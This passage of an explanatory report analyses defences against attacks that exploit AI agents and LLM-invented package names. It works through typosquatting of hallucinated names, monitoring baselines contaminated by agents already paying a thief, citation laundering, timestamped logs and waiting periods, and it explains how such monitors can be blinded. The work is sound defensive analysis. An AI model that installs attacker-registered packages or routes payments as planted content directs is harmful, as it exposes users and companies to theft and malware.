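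Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 to keep it from attackers. After the first day, the empty package still got one to four downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions. Before Eriksen registered it, a lookup in npm would have found nothing, which was better evidence than the hundreds of mentions a web search would have found.

### Bad behaviour in the baseline

A company's own log can contain a false history. Suppose the company's agents are already sending payments to a thief when the company starts recording their normal activity. The baseline will then include the thief's account as a known account, and later payments to it will raise no alert.

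If a share q of all calls pay the thief, the chance that a log of n calls contains at least one such payment is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose one call in 100,000 pays the thief. The table combines this with the earlier example of 22,000 rare but harmless commands, each with a probability of one in a million.

| Length of the log | Normal calls flagged | Chance that the thief's account is in the log |
|---|---|---|
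| 100,000 calls | 2% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 calls | 0.8% | over 99.99% |

A longer log reduces false alerts, but it is also more likely to contain the theft.

A contaminated log can still expose new behaviour. If a second thief appears after the log is complete, the first payment to that thief's account raises an alert. The problem is greatest for behaviour that was already common, such as OpenAI's agents' use of message boards for two months before the Hugging Face attack.

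### Why a hit loses more than a miss

Laundering turns a miss into a hit, so it mostly weakens the inference that an item with a record is safe. Let h be the share of invented package names that now have an entry, and g the share of genuine names that the lookup misses. The odds that a name is invented are then multiplied by

(1 − h) / g if the lookup finds nothing, and

h / (1 − g) if it finds an entry.

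The table uses the earlier assumptions that 4% of names are invented and that the lookup misses one genuine name in 1,000.

| Invented names that have an entry | Probability that a name is invented after a miss | Probability that a name is invented after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| 1.1%, as Churilov found | 98% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 95% | 2% |
| 90% | 81% | 3.6% |

If 90% of invented names had an entry, finding one would lower the probability that a name was invented only from 4% to 3.6%. Finding no entry would still be strong evidence that the name was invented. But the check would flag only one invented name in ten, so a company that received few alerts might wrongly conclude that it had few problems.

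The 1.1% row weights all names equally. An attacker would prefer to register the names that models repeat most often, so the share of developers who receive an invented name that has been registered could be higher.

### Dating the record

A company can protect its own history with an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not change or delete old ones. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. If an outside service also signs the date of each entry, nobody can add an account to the supplier list today and pretend it has been there since 2023.

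If the clock is trustworthy, the log proves when somebody recorded an entry, but not that the entry was true. Churilov finalized his research plan before checking the registers, but he acknowledges that the dates are self-attested because the plan was in a local repository. Honest newcomers lose little from such a log, but they can't use it to prove a real history that nobody recorded at the time.

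A checker who knows when an entry first appeared can compare that date with the claim, as Churilov did. All 25 of his late registrations fail this test, even though a simple lookup now finds them. If an old domain has been registered again, its age should be counted from the latest registration. Copies of a photo posted after the first upload shouldn't count as evidence that it is genuine.

Errors in these dates can hurt honest people. If a package's author deleted old files from PyPI, the earliest visible upload may be later than the true first one. A check that relied on that date could wrongly flag a genuine package as a late registration.

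### Counting independent sources

The 237 repositories that mentioned "react-codeshift" count as one source, because all of them copied the same batch of files. Suppose an index is eight times as likely to list a real paper as an invented one. If three indexes list a paper, the odds that it is real are multiplied by 8³ = 512 if each index verified it separately, but only by eight if two of them copied the third.

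The best sources have the item itself, not just a citation to it. Tay notes that two scholarly indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear to show only references they can match to a work they have indexed. This avoids the entries Google Scholar has for papers known only from citations, but loose matching can still link a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title.

A common error can look as if it arose independently each time. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers from three conferences that cited a real paper under the same wrong title. They suspect the wrong title came from a website's button for copying references.

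Purchased citations are another problem, because the seller can spread them across many documents. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a conference submission with 91 citations, all but four from preprint servers. A researcher opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited the submission and found no reference to it.

Requiring several sources is also hard on beginners, whose early work may be available only on one university's website.

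### Waiting before trusting a new entry

A company can refuse to install any package less than, for example, 30 days old. This gives security firms time to find malware and removes the benefit of registering an invented name just before an attack. But 80 of the packages in Koi's case were uploaded in September and October 2025 and were still active when Koi found the campaign in October, so a wait of a few days might not have been enough.

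Attackers can also gain a clean record by waiting. TechRadar's *There are more malicious domains online than ever before* describes a study of domains that owners seemed to have left unused for this purpose. The study found some kind of danger in 22.3% of them, although only 3.8% were clearly malicious.

A package with a real history can also be malicious. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes a package that stole users' login tokens for a month, even though it had an active repository and a steady development history. A waiting period for the package's name would not have prevented this. A waiting period for each new version might have helped, but it would also have delayed urgent security fixes.

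Waiting also makes a miss less informative. If 2% of the genuine packages people request are less than 30 days old, the rule treats all of them as missing. With the earlier 4% base rate, the probability that a flagged name is invented falls from 98% to about 67%, even if the rule flags every invented name. Developers of new genuine packages lose a month of users, and if everybody waits, fewer people will try the software and report problems.

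### Reviewing the baseline

To prevent contamination, somebody has to check the recorded behaviour before the company treats it as normal. Reviewing all 100,000 logged calls at $20 each would cost $2 million. Checking the accounts of 200 suppliers would cost $4,000, so it makes sense to start with the few details that can cause the most damage.

Reviewers will miss some thefts. If they miss one in five, the accounts involved enter the record with a person's approval, which may make later reviewers less suspicious. The company can limit the damage by noting who approved each account and why, and by checking the account again when its payments change sharply.

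The company also has to repeat the work when suppliers change banks. An honest supplier can shorten the delay by confirming its details through a contact the company already trusts, but a newcomer with no such contact has to wait for the full check.
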